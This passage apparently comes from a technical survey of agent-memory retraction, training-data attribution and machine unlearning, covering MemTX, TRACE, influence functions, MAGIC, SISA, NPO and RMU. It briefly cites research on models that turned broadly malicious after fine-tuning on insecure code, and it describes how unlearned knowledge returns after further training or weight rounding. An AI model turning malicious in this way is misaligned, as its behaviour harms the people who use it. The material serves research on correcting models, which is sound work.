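*Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's beliefs from the changes it has made in the world, because an agent can correct its notes but can't unsend an e-mail. It borrows from a database technique called a *saga*, which divides a long job into steps and pairs each with a compensating step, such as a cancellation for a booking. The paper classes an action as irreversible if nothing can compensate for it or if doing so would take too many resources.

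*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that few could undo the effects of a bad record, and fewer still could undo effects outside the agent. In most of the systems, an agent that learned a record was bad would have no list of the decisions the record had influenced.

*MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a check before the agent acts, because some actions can't be undone. For example, a customer-service agent might look up order 841 and note that it qualifies for a refund. MemTX treats this note as a draft. To confirm it, the agent must submit it for checks of its evidence, its dates, and whether it conflicts with other records or depends on a belief that is being withdrawn. The agent can't issue the refund until it has confirmed or discarded the draft.

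If the belief later proves wrong, what happens next depends on the type of item:

- MemTX revokes other beliefs that came from it.
- It sets aside summaries and profiles for rebuilding from surviving sources.
- It records that reversible actions need compensation.
- It logs irreversible actions, such as the refund, as effects that have escaped.

Li and colleagues compared nine methods on 24 simulated refund tasks with five models. Only MemTX caused no harmful refunds with any model. With GPT-5.5, the strongest model tested, another method that also withdrew dependent beliefs scored slightly higher than MemTX on the main set of 90 tasks (77.8% versus 75.6%), but it caused harm in a quarter of the refund tasks. Using a more capable model therefore didn't make the check unnecessary.

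In these tests, MemTX's check blocked an irreversible action only while unconfirmed drafts were waiting. A stricter setting also requires at least one fully confirmed belief, but that belief can be unrelated to the action. MemTX records that compensation is needed but doesn't carry it out.

Each tool also has a fixed label, reversible or irreversible, even though an action's reversibility can change over time. A refund, for example, may be reversible only until the bank settles it. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes that every tool declare how to undo its actions. Existing labels, such as "read-only" and "destructive", leave out which action would reverse the effect, who may restore the old state, what compensation would cost and how long the option lasts.

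### Conflicts that nobody recorded

A new event can undermine a memory even when no link between them is recorded, as with the travel recommendation for a dropped destination. *TRACE* addresses this problem for an agent that returns to a team after an absence. Restoring all the agent's memories would bring back outdated ones, and starting with none would discard those that are still valid.

TRACE first runs a broad scan that lists every event during the absence that might undermine a memory. A second check compares each event with the memory, using the original records, and decides whether the event makes the memory unusable for the current task. A suspected conflict counts only if this check confirms it, so the agent does not discard a memory just because a later event concerns the same topic.

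On a test of unannounced changes with a Qwen3.5 model, TRACE answered 52.3% of questions correctly, compared with 30.0% for a reimplementation of MemTX. Removing TRACE's handling of unannounced changes lowered its score by 25.8 percentage points and its success at rejecting outdated information by 31. TRACE had no consistent advantage when new records stated what they replaced. CUPMem, which revises the memory whenever new information arrives, was more accurate than TRACE on a smaller test (80.6% against 58.9%) but used about four times as many tokens.

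The agent keeps an outdated memory if the scan misses a conflict, and loses a useful one if the second check is too broad. TRACE also did worse after longer absences, with accuracy on the smaller test falling from 73.3% for early returns to 43.3% for late ones.

### Retraction inside one conversation

*Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tracks dependencies within a single conversation. A language model sorts each message into one or more of eight operations, such as making an observation, proposing a hypothesis or revising a claim. Ordinary software then updates a map of what each claim depends on. In one scenario, a team chooses software for shared editing on the assumption that it won't need to support long-running documents. If it later does need to, the map should flag the choice of software but not the team's separate decision about access control.

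When given the correct dependencies, the software followed the links all the way and found exactly the right set of affected conclusions in all 64 scenarios taken from RECON. Looking only one step ahead gave the right set in 13. GPT-4o also got all 64 right when given just the relevant chain of reasoning, and 61 when given the full record. The software's main advantage over GPT-4o is therefore its predictability and speed. It takes less than a microsecond, even after 2,000 turns of conversation.

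The map treats every premise listed for an entry as necessary. If one entry for claim Z listed trials A, B and C, retracting A would flag Z by mistake, even though B and C together still support it. Someone can avoid this by entering Z twice, once with A as its support and once with B and C.

### When the record is incomplete

These results depend to different degrees on having the right links:

| Work | Where the links come from | What requires complete links | What holds without them |
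|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | The method assumes a complete record | No affected item stays in use | Existing systems leave most affected items in use |
| Xu and colleagues | The scoring software knows them, but the memory system may not | Flagging only the items that changed | Detection and repair can fail separately |
| Wang and colleagues | Annotators supply them | Dependent records get the right state | Rewriting records in place loses history |
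| Li and colleagues | Agents declare them | Repair reaches every dependent item | The agent can't act while a draft is waiting |
| *TRACE* | A model looks for conflicts | Nothing, though it needs the original records | It rejects more outdated memories after unannounced changes |
| He and colleagues | The test supplies them, or a model extracts them | Exact results in all 64 scenarios | Better answers after someone revises a premise |

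A few missing links can leave many affected items in use, because one missing link can hide everything beyond it. When Zhao and colleagues removed 1% of the links, 17.7% of the affected items stayed in use. When they removed 5%, 61.8% did.

A list of sources can also be complete when a model writes it and become incomplete later. Suppose a memory lists Ana and Ben as a person's important contacts and cites their meetings. A month later, Chloé has had enough meetings to qualify, but none of them had happened when the model wrote the list. The original answer depended on the absence of those meetings. Doyle's out-lists can express that dependence, but a list of citations can't. In MemShift, a system that watched only the cited records and the definition missed 16.9% of the changed items after changes to the records and 32.4% after changes of definition, mostly because of records that became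 relevant later.

A cruder system rechecked an item whenever anything new arrived in the relevant calendar or mailbox. It missed at most 0.6% of the changed items but recomputed at least 99.3% of the unchanged ones. That much recomputation may be acceptable for a small memory.

Agents can also copy text without recording where it came from. In one group of tests in the MemTX study, an agent copied private information into a shared summary and then acted on it. All nine methods failed every case in this group with every model, because software can't follow a link that the agent never recorded.

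Having a model extract the links works well on tidy text. In a logic test with explicit edits, GPT-4o registered 4,355 of the 4,361 steps that removed a premise the conclusion relied on. The benefit was smaller on long, ordinary conversations. For questions about revised premises, the average score reported by He and colleagues was 0.249, against 0.202 for a plain search of the conversation. They found no significant difference when every premise still held.

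Even with a complete record of the memory, repairing the memory does not repair the model's weights. Zhao and colleagues tested a skill that developers had trained into the weights of a small model. Repairing only the stored items stopped the agent from using outdated ones, but a score for how well the model suppressed the withdrawn training data rose only from 8.7% to 12.5%. Changing only the weights raised that score to 85.7%, but 83.4% of later actions still used outdated information from the memory. Doing both eliminated the use of outdated items and raised the suppression score to 86.4%. The program could attempt to repair the weights only because its records identified the training data behind the skill.

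## Estimating which training data shaped a model's output

There is usually no record linking a model's behaviour to particular training data. *Data attribution* methods try to estimate the link afterwards, by estimating how an output would change if the developer retrained the model without one training example. This change measures causal dependence, with the source removed from the training data and not just from the model's input.

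Retraining a model without a given example measures that example's effect directly, but it takes a separate training run for every example. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) worked with 365 million passages of web text. Researchers therefore try to estimate the effects of all the examples from one or a few training runs.

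### Leaving out one number

Suppose a model has a single weight, θ, and learns the mean of four numbers: 2, 4, 6 and 28. Training minimises the average of the losses ½(θ − x)², which is lowest at θ = 10. Without 28, the mean would be 4, so removing 28 changes the model's output by −6.

An *influence function* estimates this change without refitting the model. Give the number 28 a weighting w, where 1 means that it is in the data and 0 means that it is out. The mean is then

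θ(w) = (12 + 28w) / (3 + w).

At w = 1, the slope of this curve is 72/16 = 4.5. If the slope stayed the same down to w = 0, the mean would fall by 4.5, so the first-order estimate of the change is −4.5. The true change is −6 because the curve gets steeper as w falls, reaching a slope of 8 at w = 0.

A neural network has no simple formula for θ(w), but software can estimate the slope from two properties of the trained model. The *gradient* of an example's loss, ∇ℓ, shows how the loss changes as the weights move. For 28 it is 10 − 28 = −18. The *Hessian*, H, describes how sharply the average loss curves around its minimum, and here it is 1. At the minimum, the gradients of all the examples cancel out. Taking one example away leaves the others unbalanced, and the curvature determines how far the weights then move. For one example out of n,

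change in weights ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹∇ℓ = ¼ × 1 × (−18) = −4.5.

In a model with many weights, the gradient is a list with one number for each weight, and the Hessian is a table with a row and a column for each weight. Multiplying the estimated change in the weights by the gradient of a particular output gives the estimated change in that output.

The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, point out that developers rarely train language models that far, and that the usual mathematical fixes change what the formula estimates.

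Methods can also disagree because they estimate different kinds of influence. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, used a simple image classifier for which they could calculate several of these accurately. The ranking of the training data differed depending on whether they measured the effect of removing an example, giving it extra weight or taking one more training step on it. A retraction depends on the effect of removal, so a method designed to choose useful data for further training may give the wrong ranking.

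### The same number twice

Now suppose the data contain 28 twice. The mean of 2, 4, 6, 28 and 28 is 13.6. Removing one copy lowers it to 10, a change of −3.6, while removing both lowers it to 4, a change of −9.6. Adding the effects of removing each copy alone gives only −7.2.

The gap widens with more copies. With ten copies, the mean is about 22.5. Removing one changes the mean by −0.46, while removing all ten changes it by −18.46, four times the sum of the single effects, because each copy matters little while the others remain. The gradients also shrink, from −18 with one copy to about −5.5 with ten, because the model already fits the number 28 more closely.

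Most attribution methods score documents one at a time and add up the scores. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) explains that this is attractive because software can calculate the scores once and then pick the top documents for a group of any size. But the total ignores how the documents interact, so fifty documents that share a false claim may each have a score near zero.

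### Methods for large models

A model with a billion weights has a Hessian with a billion rows and a billion columns, so nobody can calculate it in full. Researchers adapted influence functions to neural networks in 2017. By 2023 they had applied them to a language model with 52 billion weights, using EK-FAC, a method that approximates the Hessian one layer at a time.

Chang and colleagues' method, TrackStar, compresses the gradient of each passage to 65,536 numbers and stores them. For a model with 8 billion weights and all 365 million passages, the store took up 87 terabytes. Building it takes a lot of computation, but it can then be reused for any number of questions.

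*TRAK* (2023) also compresses gradients and averages its scores over several trained models or several saved stages of one model. One of its experiments used 100 saved models and 4,000 numbers per gradient. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) found that treating the model as linear adds substantial error, but the scores still separate very influential examples from unimportant ones. Compressing the gradients too much can erase that distinction.

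To build *datamodels*, which don't use gradients, researchers train many models on random subsets of the data, then fit a formula that predicts a model's output based on which examples were in its subset. This works well for small models, but Chang and colleagues rule it out for pretraining a large language model, which is expensive to do even once.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, instead calculate the slope through the whole training run:

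1. They train the model once, with every random choice fixed.
2. They calculate how the output would respond to a small change in the final weights.
3. They go back through the training steps in reverse. At each step, they work out how the examples used there affected the output, and how the output would respond to a change in the weights before that step.
4. They add up each example's contributions over all the steps.

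MAGIC computes an exact slope, even if training hasn't reached a minimum. But it is still a slope, so for the number 28 it would give −4.5 instead of −6. One backward pass takes about three to five times as much compute as training the model, and covers only one output. The training procedure must also respond smoothly to small changes in the data. Ilyas and Engstrom can often achieve this by training for a few hundred steps first, but the method then leaves out the data from those steps.

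Text matching is much simpler. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches trillions of tokens of training text for passages that also occur in a model's output. It uses a sorted index of the text to find the longest exact matches quickly, then ranks the documents that contain them. This is possible for the OLMo models because their developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data.

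OLMoTrace would have been useful for a phrase like "vegetative electron microscopy", which is rare and always worded the same way. But a match shows where the words occur, not what caused the model to write them. A search for "the drug lowers mortality" would also find "we found no evidence that the drug lowers mortality". The search also fails when the text is reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. It did well on snippets of seven tokens but much worse than a rival method on snippets longer than 15 tokens, because each new name broke the match into short pieces that many documents shared.

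### Scoring the predictions

The usual test of an attribution method is the *linear datamodeling score* (LDS). *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) defines it for one output as

LDS = ρ( f(S₁), …, f(Sₘ) ; g(S₁), …, g(Sₘ) ).

Each S is a random subset of the training data, f(S) is the output of a model retrained on that subset, and g(S) is the sum of the attribution scores of the examples in S. The rank correlation ρ is 1 if the predictions put the retrained models in exactly the right order and about 0 if they are no better than chance. Researchers average the score over many outputs.

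The score measures how well the estimates rank the true changes, not how close they are in size. In the example with 2, 4, 6 and 28, the first-order estimate for each number is exactly three quarters of the true change, so the LDS for removing one number at a time is still a perfect 1.

Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion weights, and removed a random 1% of the fine-tuning data. MAGIC scored 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than chance. MAGIC's scores fell as more data were removed, because the slope predicts the effects of larger changes less accurately.

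Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, developed SPELL to reduce the computation needed to trace many outputs. SPELL runs each backward pass on a weighted mixture of outputs rather than a single output, and estimates the separate effects from a limited number of mixtures. The researchers tested it on 500 outputs from an image classifier and 500 from a 92-million-weight language model fine-tuned on 2,048 pieces of text from simple stories.

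| Model | Data removed | LDS with 500 passes (MAGIC) | LDS with 100 passes (SPELL) | LDS with 50 passes (SPELL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 1% | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Image classifier | 5% | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Language model | 1% | 0.995 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Language model | 5% | 0.996 | 0.55 | 0.39 |

SPELL beat the other affordable methods at these budgets, but saving four fifths of the backward passes cost about half the score.

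These are the most accurate results for language models, but they cover only fine-tuning, so they don't show where a model learned something during the much longer first stage of training. They also cover only the removal of random subsets of the data. If fifty documents make the same false claim, removing a random 1% of the data will usually remove at most one of them. A method can therefore have a nearly perfect LDS and still fail to predict the effect of removing all fifty.

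### Fifty documents with the same claim

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested this kind of redundancy. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about 4 billion weights, on invented facts, such as that a made-up function always returns the same value, so the model could have learned them only from the fine-tuning documents. For a fact taught by N documents, they counted how many of those documents were among the N with the highest attribution scores.

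TRAK found about 90% of the right documents when each function had one document, but fewer than 10% when each had fifty. EK-FAC's share fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents worded like the test questions reduced TRAK's share to almost zero.

One cause is the same shrinking gradient that occurred with the ten copies of 28. Training normally uses the loss −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. Yu and colleagues compare this loss with the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)]. The gradient of the usual loss equals the gradient of the negative log-odds multiplied by 1 − p. If the model is already 99% sure of the correct token, the usual gradient is a hundredth of the log-odds gradient, even if that token states the fact in question.

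The other cause is averaging the score over every token in a document, when only a few tokens state the fact. Yu and colleagues switched to the log-odds gradient and averaged only the highest-scoring tokens. Across six methods, the share of correct documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points. In one test with fifty documents per fact and misleading extra documents, a method that only compares gradients went from finding 1% of the correct documents to finding 100%.

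They also tested an existing set of real facts by removing the top-ranked documents and retraining the model. Removing the documents TRAK ranked highest lowered the model's accuracy on those facts by 40% with the log-odds gradient, compared with 8% without it. The largest drop was 46%, from EK-FAC with both changes. The new scores are much better than the old ones at identifying groups of documents that matter, but the model still answered many of the questions correctly without those documents.

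A plain word search did well on the invented functions, because each function's name appeared only in its own documents. A medical claim that authors phrase in many ways would probably be harder to find.

### Influential documents that don't state the fact

The documents that most influence an answer are often not the ones that support it. Chang and colleagues compared TrackStar with BM25, a standard search method that ranks documents by the words they share with a query. BM25 was better at finding passages that stated a fact, while TrackStar was better at finding passages that affected the model. On average, one extra training step on a passage chosen by TrackStar raised the probability of the correct answer more than 2.5 times as much as a step on one chosen by BM25.

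For example, the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa. TrackStar's top passage was about a different man named Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may have guessed the city from the name. In other cases, a high-ranking passage only repeated the answer many times or had no obvious connection with the question.

This comparison is imperfect because an extra training step on a passage is not the same as removing the passage from the original run. The model may have learned a common fact so early that the passages stating it have little effect by the end of training.

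Sindlinger and colleagues came closer to a removal test. They trained one model on English Wikipedia and another on a version without the sentences that linked the two names in each fact, such as Paris and France. They also removed sentences with only one of the names, unless that name was very common. The full model got 20.5% of the 3,221 facts that appeared often enough in Wikipedia right, and the filtered model still got 17.3% right. Some of these answers were probably right by chance, and the filter may have missed some mentions.

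The researchers then looked at facts that the full model had learned and the filtered one hadn't. Among the ten sentences that an EK-FAC-like method ranked highest for each fact, 19% contained both names and 66% contained just one, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Short sentences like this ranked high partly because the method adjusts for the size of each gradient, which gives a single name in a short sentence more weight. But mentions of one name can also have a real effect, by making that name a more likely answer to any question.

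Attribution estimates causal dependence rather than groundedness, and the difference matters for retraction. Suppose that M1's answer about the drug depends most on hundreds of sound articles reporting that similar drugs lower mortality. Deleting those articles might change the answer, but it would be over-retraction, because nothing is wrong with them.

### Randomness between training runs

A model's starting weights and the order of its training data are usually random, so two runs on the same data produce different models. Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected squared error of a prediction into two parts. One is the gap between the prediction and the average output over many runs. The other is the variation of the runs around that average, which no attribution method can reduce because the runs all use the same data.

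MAGIC removes the variation by keeping the starting weights and the data order fixed. It therefore estimates how M1 itself would have turned out without trial A. A developer who plans to train a replacement from a new random start needs the average over several runs, which they can get by repeating the calculation for each run.

Older methods are less stable. *f-INE* (2025) found that the scores from influence functions, TRAK and a third gradient method changed considerably when the researchers changed only the order of the training data. Measuring true effects also takes many training runs. To check the effects of just 50 training examples, *LoRIF* (2026) used 50 random starts. For each start, the researchers trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each left out a different example, for a total of 2,550 runs.

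Averaging over training runs can also hide a data point's effect. In a small example from *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025), removing one data point hardly changed the average prediction but made predictions vary much more from run to run. The paper therefore proposes comparing the full distribution of outputs with and without a data point.

Even with the randomness fixed, an estimate can fail because it assumes the wrong training procedure. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) note that many methods assume a simple rule for updating the weights, while most developers use the more complicated AdamW. Accounting for AdamW raised the rank correlation between the estimates and the results of retraining from 0.37 to 0.73 for GPT-2 in one setting. For Llama 3.2-1B, it rose from 0.33 to 0.67 when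 each training step was small, but only from 0.16 to 0.28 when the steps were larger. These tests measured the effect of leaving an example out of a single training step, which is easier to predict than the effect of removing it from the whole run.

### From a bad document to its outputs

After the retraction of trial A, the developer of M1 knows which document is bad and wants to find the answers that document affected. Running MAGIC backwards from every possible answer would take far too much compute.

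The same mathematics also works forwards. Software can lower A's weighting slightly at the start and follow the effect through each training step to find the direction in which the final weights would move. Comparing this direction with the gradient of an answer gives A's estimated effect on that answer, so one pass through training could be enough to estimate A's effect on thousands of answers. Chen and colleagues use such forward passes as a step in their method. Mlodozeniec and colleagues show that the memory needed doesn't grow with the length of training. This looks like the most promising approach for a single retracted document or a known group of them, although it needs the original data, their order and the starting weights.

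The estimate still covers only the questions someone thinks to ask. A developer would probably include questions about mortality but might miss one about hospital budgets that assumes the drug works. The estimate can also be close to zero for a good reason, for example because M1 also learned claim Z from trials B and C.

The developer should first look for other documents that repeat A's result, such as reviews and news stories, and treat them as a group. Leaving them out would repeat the mistake of removing one copy of the number 28 and concluding that the number has little effect.

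### From a bad output to its documents

Chang and colleagues used TrackStar to trace 1,592 of their model's incorrect answers back to training passages. For 28.5% of them, at least one of the top ten passages supported the model's answer, often because the answer was correct in another sense. For instance, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor where the answer key had "comedian". More often, the top passages matched only part of the question, which suggests that the model was guessing. There may therefore be no erroneous document behind a wrong answer for a developer to retract.

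Attribution has worked better for broad behaviour that comes from fine-tuning. *Concept Influence* (2026) examined models that had become generally malicious after fine-tuning on narrow data, such as insecure computer code. Removing the examples with the highest attribution scores and retraining Qwen2.5-7B made the malicious behaviour much weaker, while training on only the top-scoring 10–20% could make it worse than training on everything. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) applied a faster method to about a million fine-tuning examples and removed the 20% most closely aligned with unsafe answers. Losing that much data may be acceptable when the aim is a safer model, but it would be extreme for correcting one false claim.

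Removing the top-scoring documents doesn't always work. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty et al., 2026) discusses an attempt to make a small language model less abusive. Leaving out the top 10% of documents reduced toxic output by no more than 10%. Leaving out half reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Many documents had scored highly because of common words or a few stray tokens. When the researchers instead penalised about 2% of tokens during training, toxic output fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level, with little loss of fluency. The harmful influence was in small parts of documents, so removing whole documents discarded a lot of sound text.

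Matlin and colleagues also warn that a successful removal shows only that the change helped, not that the researchers' explanation was right. If deleting a hundred documents stops M1 from recommending the drug, the cause could be the loss of the false result from trial A or the loss of nearly everything the model knew about the drug. A developer can check for the broader loss by asking M1 about other facts from the same documents.

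Attribution scores are best used to choose which documents to test by retraining. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the scores corresponded only weakly to the real effects of removing or reweighting data in language models. Retraining is more reliable but requires much more computation. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, it took about 5,700 GPU hours. A large commercial model would need far more, so developers look for ways to remove a document's influence from the existing weights.

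## Removing a training record's influence from the weights

A developer who wants trial A out of model M1 can delete it from the training data and retrain the model from scratch. Most research on *machine unlearning* aims to get a similar result from the existing model with less computation. The records to remove are called the *forget set*, and the rest of the training data is called the *retain set*.

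### What counts as removed

Because training is partly random, retraining M1 without trial A could produce any of many slightly different models. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) therefore defines unlearning as *exact* if training on a record and then removing it produces each possible model with the same probability as training without that record from the start.

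The approximate version allows two tolerances, ε and δ. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give the usual definition. For every set R of possible models,

P(unlearned model is in R) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in R) + δ,

and the same must hold with "unlearned" and "retrained" swapped. When both tolerances are zero, unlearning is exact. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, the two probabilities can differ by a factor of at most 1.11, and with ε = 1 by a factor of 2.72. Roughly speaking, δ is the chance that the limit set by ε fails.

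Neither definition requires the model to get the removed record wrong. If M1 retrained without trial A would still learn from trials B and C that the drug lowers mortality, a correctly unlearned M1 should still output that claim. The standard is therefore liveness, with the training procedure as the maker. Meeting this standard doesn't guarantee groundedness, because the retrained M1 could learn the claim from news stories about trial A.

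Triantafillou and colleagues call removing the influence of training records *untraining*. They would reserve "unlearning" for removing everything the records exemplify, such as a dangerous skill. Untraining a typical record may need no change to the weights, because the model would have predicted it without training on it. Untraining an odd record, such as a photograph of a cat labelled "chair", makes more difference.

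### Retraining one part at a time

Bourtoule and colleagues developed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced, aggregated) training to make exact unlearning cheaper:

1. The developer splits the data at random into *shards*, for example 20, with each record in only one.
2. A separate model trains on each shard, and the models exchange no information.
3. Each model receives its shard in slices, and the software saves the weights before adding each slice.
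4. To make a prediction, the 20 models vote.

To delete a record, the developer takes the one model trained on it, goes back to the weights saved before training on the record's slice, and retrains from there. The other 19 models never used the record, so they can stay as they are.

The saving shrinks quickly as the number of records to delete grows. With 20 shards, a given shard has a 95% chance of not containing a particular record. Its chance of containing none of 20 randomly placed records is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. For S shards and K records, the expected number of shards to retrain is S × [1 − (1 − 1/S)^K].

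| Records to delete | Shards to retrain, on average (of 20) | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 23% |
| 20 | 12.8 | 64% |
| 50 | 18.5 | 92% |

If fifty documents repeat trial A's result, deleting them all with SISA takes nearly as much computation as retraining everything. SISA was meant for scattered deletion requests from individuals, which Bourtoule and colleagues expected to affect about one record in a million.

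One proposal is to group records that people are likely to delete. A developer could put every document about trial A in one shard, but then only one of the 20 models would learn the trial's result, and the other 19 could outvote it.

Splitting the data can also make the models worse. Bourtoule and colleagues used 20 shards of 50 slices each. Deleting eight records from a shopping dataset was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs, deleting 39 records was only 1.36 times as fast, and the share of photographs for which the right label was among the model's five best guesses fell by 19.45 points. In another test, starting from a model already trained on public data nearly closed this accuracy gap, but SISA can't remove anything the starting model learned. SISA also has to be in place before training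 begins, so it can't help with an M1 that its developer trained in the usual way.

### A guarantee for simple models

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, change the weights directly and prove that the result meets the (ε, δ) definition. Their update is

new weights = old weights + H⁻¹Δ,

where Δ is the gradient of the removed record's loss and H is the Hessian of the total loss on the remaining records. For the model that learned the mean of 2, 4, 6 and 28, the old weight is 10 and the gradient for 28 is −18. The three remaining numbers give H = 3. The new weight is 10 − 18/3 = 4, exactly the mean of 2, 4 and 6. The influence function gave a change of −4.5 instead of −6 because it divided by the original four numbers.

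The update is exact here because the loss is a parabola. For a classifier, it leaves a small error, and even a tiny error can reveal that the record was used. Suppose only one record contains a certain word, so a model trained without it would give that word a weight of exactly zero. If the update cuts the weight from 0.5 to 0.001, the remaining 0.001 hardly affects any prediction, but it shows that the record was there. Guo and colleagues hide such traces by adding random noise to the loss when they first train the model. Each deletion uses up part of an error budget, and the developer retrains the model when the budget runs out.

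Removing a review from a classifier of film reviews this way took 0.07 seconds, compared with 61.5 seconds for retraining. However, the noise lowers accuracy. A classifier of scenes in photographs could support more than 10,000 deletions, but its accuracy fell from 88.6% to 83.3%.

The proof requires a convex loss, which has no separate minima for training to end up in. A neural network's loss has many, and leaving out a record could lead training to a different one. Guo and colleagues state that their method doesn't support such models. For a large language model, H would also be too big to calculate in full.

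Certified removal methods can still guarantee that a record's influence is removed from a simple classifier built on top of a finished network, but only if the record was used to train the classifier. The guarantee doesn't apply if M1 learned about trial A while its main network was training.

*Differential privacy* limits each record's influence during training, usually by adding noise, so a developer can delete one record and leave the model unchanged. But Triantafillou and colleagues point out that the standard limit grows from ε for one record to kε for k records. With ε = 0.1, removing one document from the training data can change the probability of any training outcome by a factor of at most 1.11. For fifty documents, the limit is e⁵, or about 148.

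### Methods for language models

For large language models, developers mostly give up the guarantee and train the existing model a little further with a different loss. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) describes the main methods. In the table, L_F is the usual loss on the forget set and L_R the usual loss on the retain set.

| Method | What the training minimises |
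|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | −L_F |
| Gradient difference | L_R − L_F |
| Negative preference optimization (NPO) | the average of (2/β) log(1 + r^β) over the forget set |
| Representation misdirection (RMU) | the average of ‖h − cu‖² over the forget set, plus α times the average of ‖h − h₀‖² over the retain set |

*Gradient ascent* reverses ordinary training to make the forget set less probable. The loss on a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to it. This loss has no upper limit. It is 0.7 when p is 50%, 4.6 when p is 1% and 9.2 when p is 0.01%, so training can keep raising it until the model stops working. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), which applies gradient ascent to summarization models trained on poisoned data, stops after at most 50 steps. It tests the model on clean data every ten steps and restores the earlier weights if quality falls below 95% of the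 original. *Gradient difference* adds normal training on the retain set at the same time, but forgetting one set while retaining the other can be hard to balance.

*NPO* weakens its updates as the text to be forgotten becomes less probable. Its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β), where r is the probability the model now gives the text divided by the probability the original model gave it, and β is a setting. With β = 1, this factor is 1 at the start and 0.2 once the text is a ninth as probable as before. The variant SimNPO drops the comparison with the original model and adjusts for the length of the text.

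*RMU* changes the list of numbers, h, that one of the model's layers produces when it processes a text. For texts in the forget set, training moves h towards a fixed random direction u, scaled by c. For texts in the retain set, it keeps h close to h₀, the numbers the original model produces.

These losses reward making the forget set improbable or unreadable, even where retraining would have left the model's predictions unchanged, because none of them measures the distance to a retrained model. Using them on trial A could therefore suppress claim Z, which B and C still support. They can also remove too little. Triantafillou and colleagues discuss a finding that models treated with gradient ascent or NPO stopped producing the target text but still gave the same information in other words.

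*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) tested 12 methods on four models for damage to neighbouring knowledge. In a test on hazardous biology and computer security with Llama 3.1 8B, three of the methods left the model almost unchanged. Another method, RMU, raised the model's *perplexity*, a measure of how badly it predicts a text, about 10,000-fold on the hazardous material. It also raised perplexity about 100-fold on related material that the model was supposed to keep, but did not affect unrelated text. After a retraction, the related material would include trials B and C.

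### What comes back

Further training for another purpose can restore what a developer removed. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) cites three studies in which fine-tuning a language model on data that contained none of the forgotten answers brought them back. Ataee and Triantafillou cite another in which a single training step recovered forgotten knowledge. M1's developer could remove trial A, fine-tune the model to write better e-mails, and bring the trial's result back without noticing.

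A fact can return even after a successful removal. *When Forgotten Facts Return* tested models that represent a network of facts as lists of numbers, and even those retrained without the forgotten facts recovered some of them after further training. A fair test therefore gives the unlearned model and a retrained one the same extra training. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) made such a comparison by fine-tuning on the forget set itself. Models treated with gradient ascent or NPO recovered the knowledge quickly. The paper's own method slowed the recovery, but less than retraining did. Because fine-tuning on the forget set gives the model the answers, *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) recommends that tests add as little information as possible.

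Compressing the weights can also undo unlearning, without any further training. Developers often round weights to a few fixed values so that a model can run on cheaper hardware. In one test in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), a model retained 13% of the targeted knowledge after unlearning and about 89% after rounding. *QUAIL* (2026) explains that rounding can erase small changes to the weights. If the permitted values are 0.1 apart and unlearning moves a weight from 0.32 to 0.34, both round to 0.3. A change one tenth the size of the gap between permitted values alters the rounded value of only about one weight in ten. Unlearning methods are vulnerable because they tend to make small changes to protect the model's other abilities.

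Coarser rounding tends to undo more of the unlearning. A 4-bit weight has 16 possible values, while an 8-bit weight has 256. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) found that 4-bit rounding generally left more of the forgotten text in the model than 8-bit rounding did. The method in *TULIP* (2026) withstood 8-bit rounding but was less effective at 4 bits. Results can vary with the text. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), 4-bit rounding raised the score for remembered knowledge by 9.4 points, to 28.8, on news articles but lowered it by 5.4 points on books.

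Rewording a question is an even simpler test. *TULIP* found that NPO and SimNPO did much worse on rephrased questions about forgotten facts. *TULIP*'s own method held up, probably because it changes the model's internal activity at the layers where the answer becomes readable, whatever the wording. Multiple-choice tests can hide such differences between methods. In one example from *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025), NPO and RMU both moved a model from the right option to the same wrong one, but the two resulting models behaved very differently when they had to answer in their own words.

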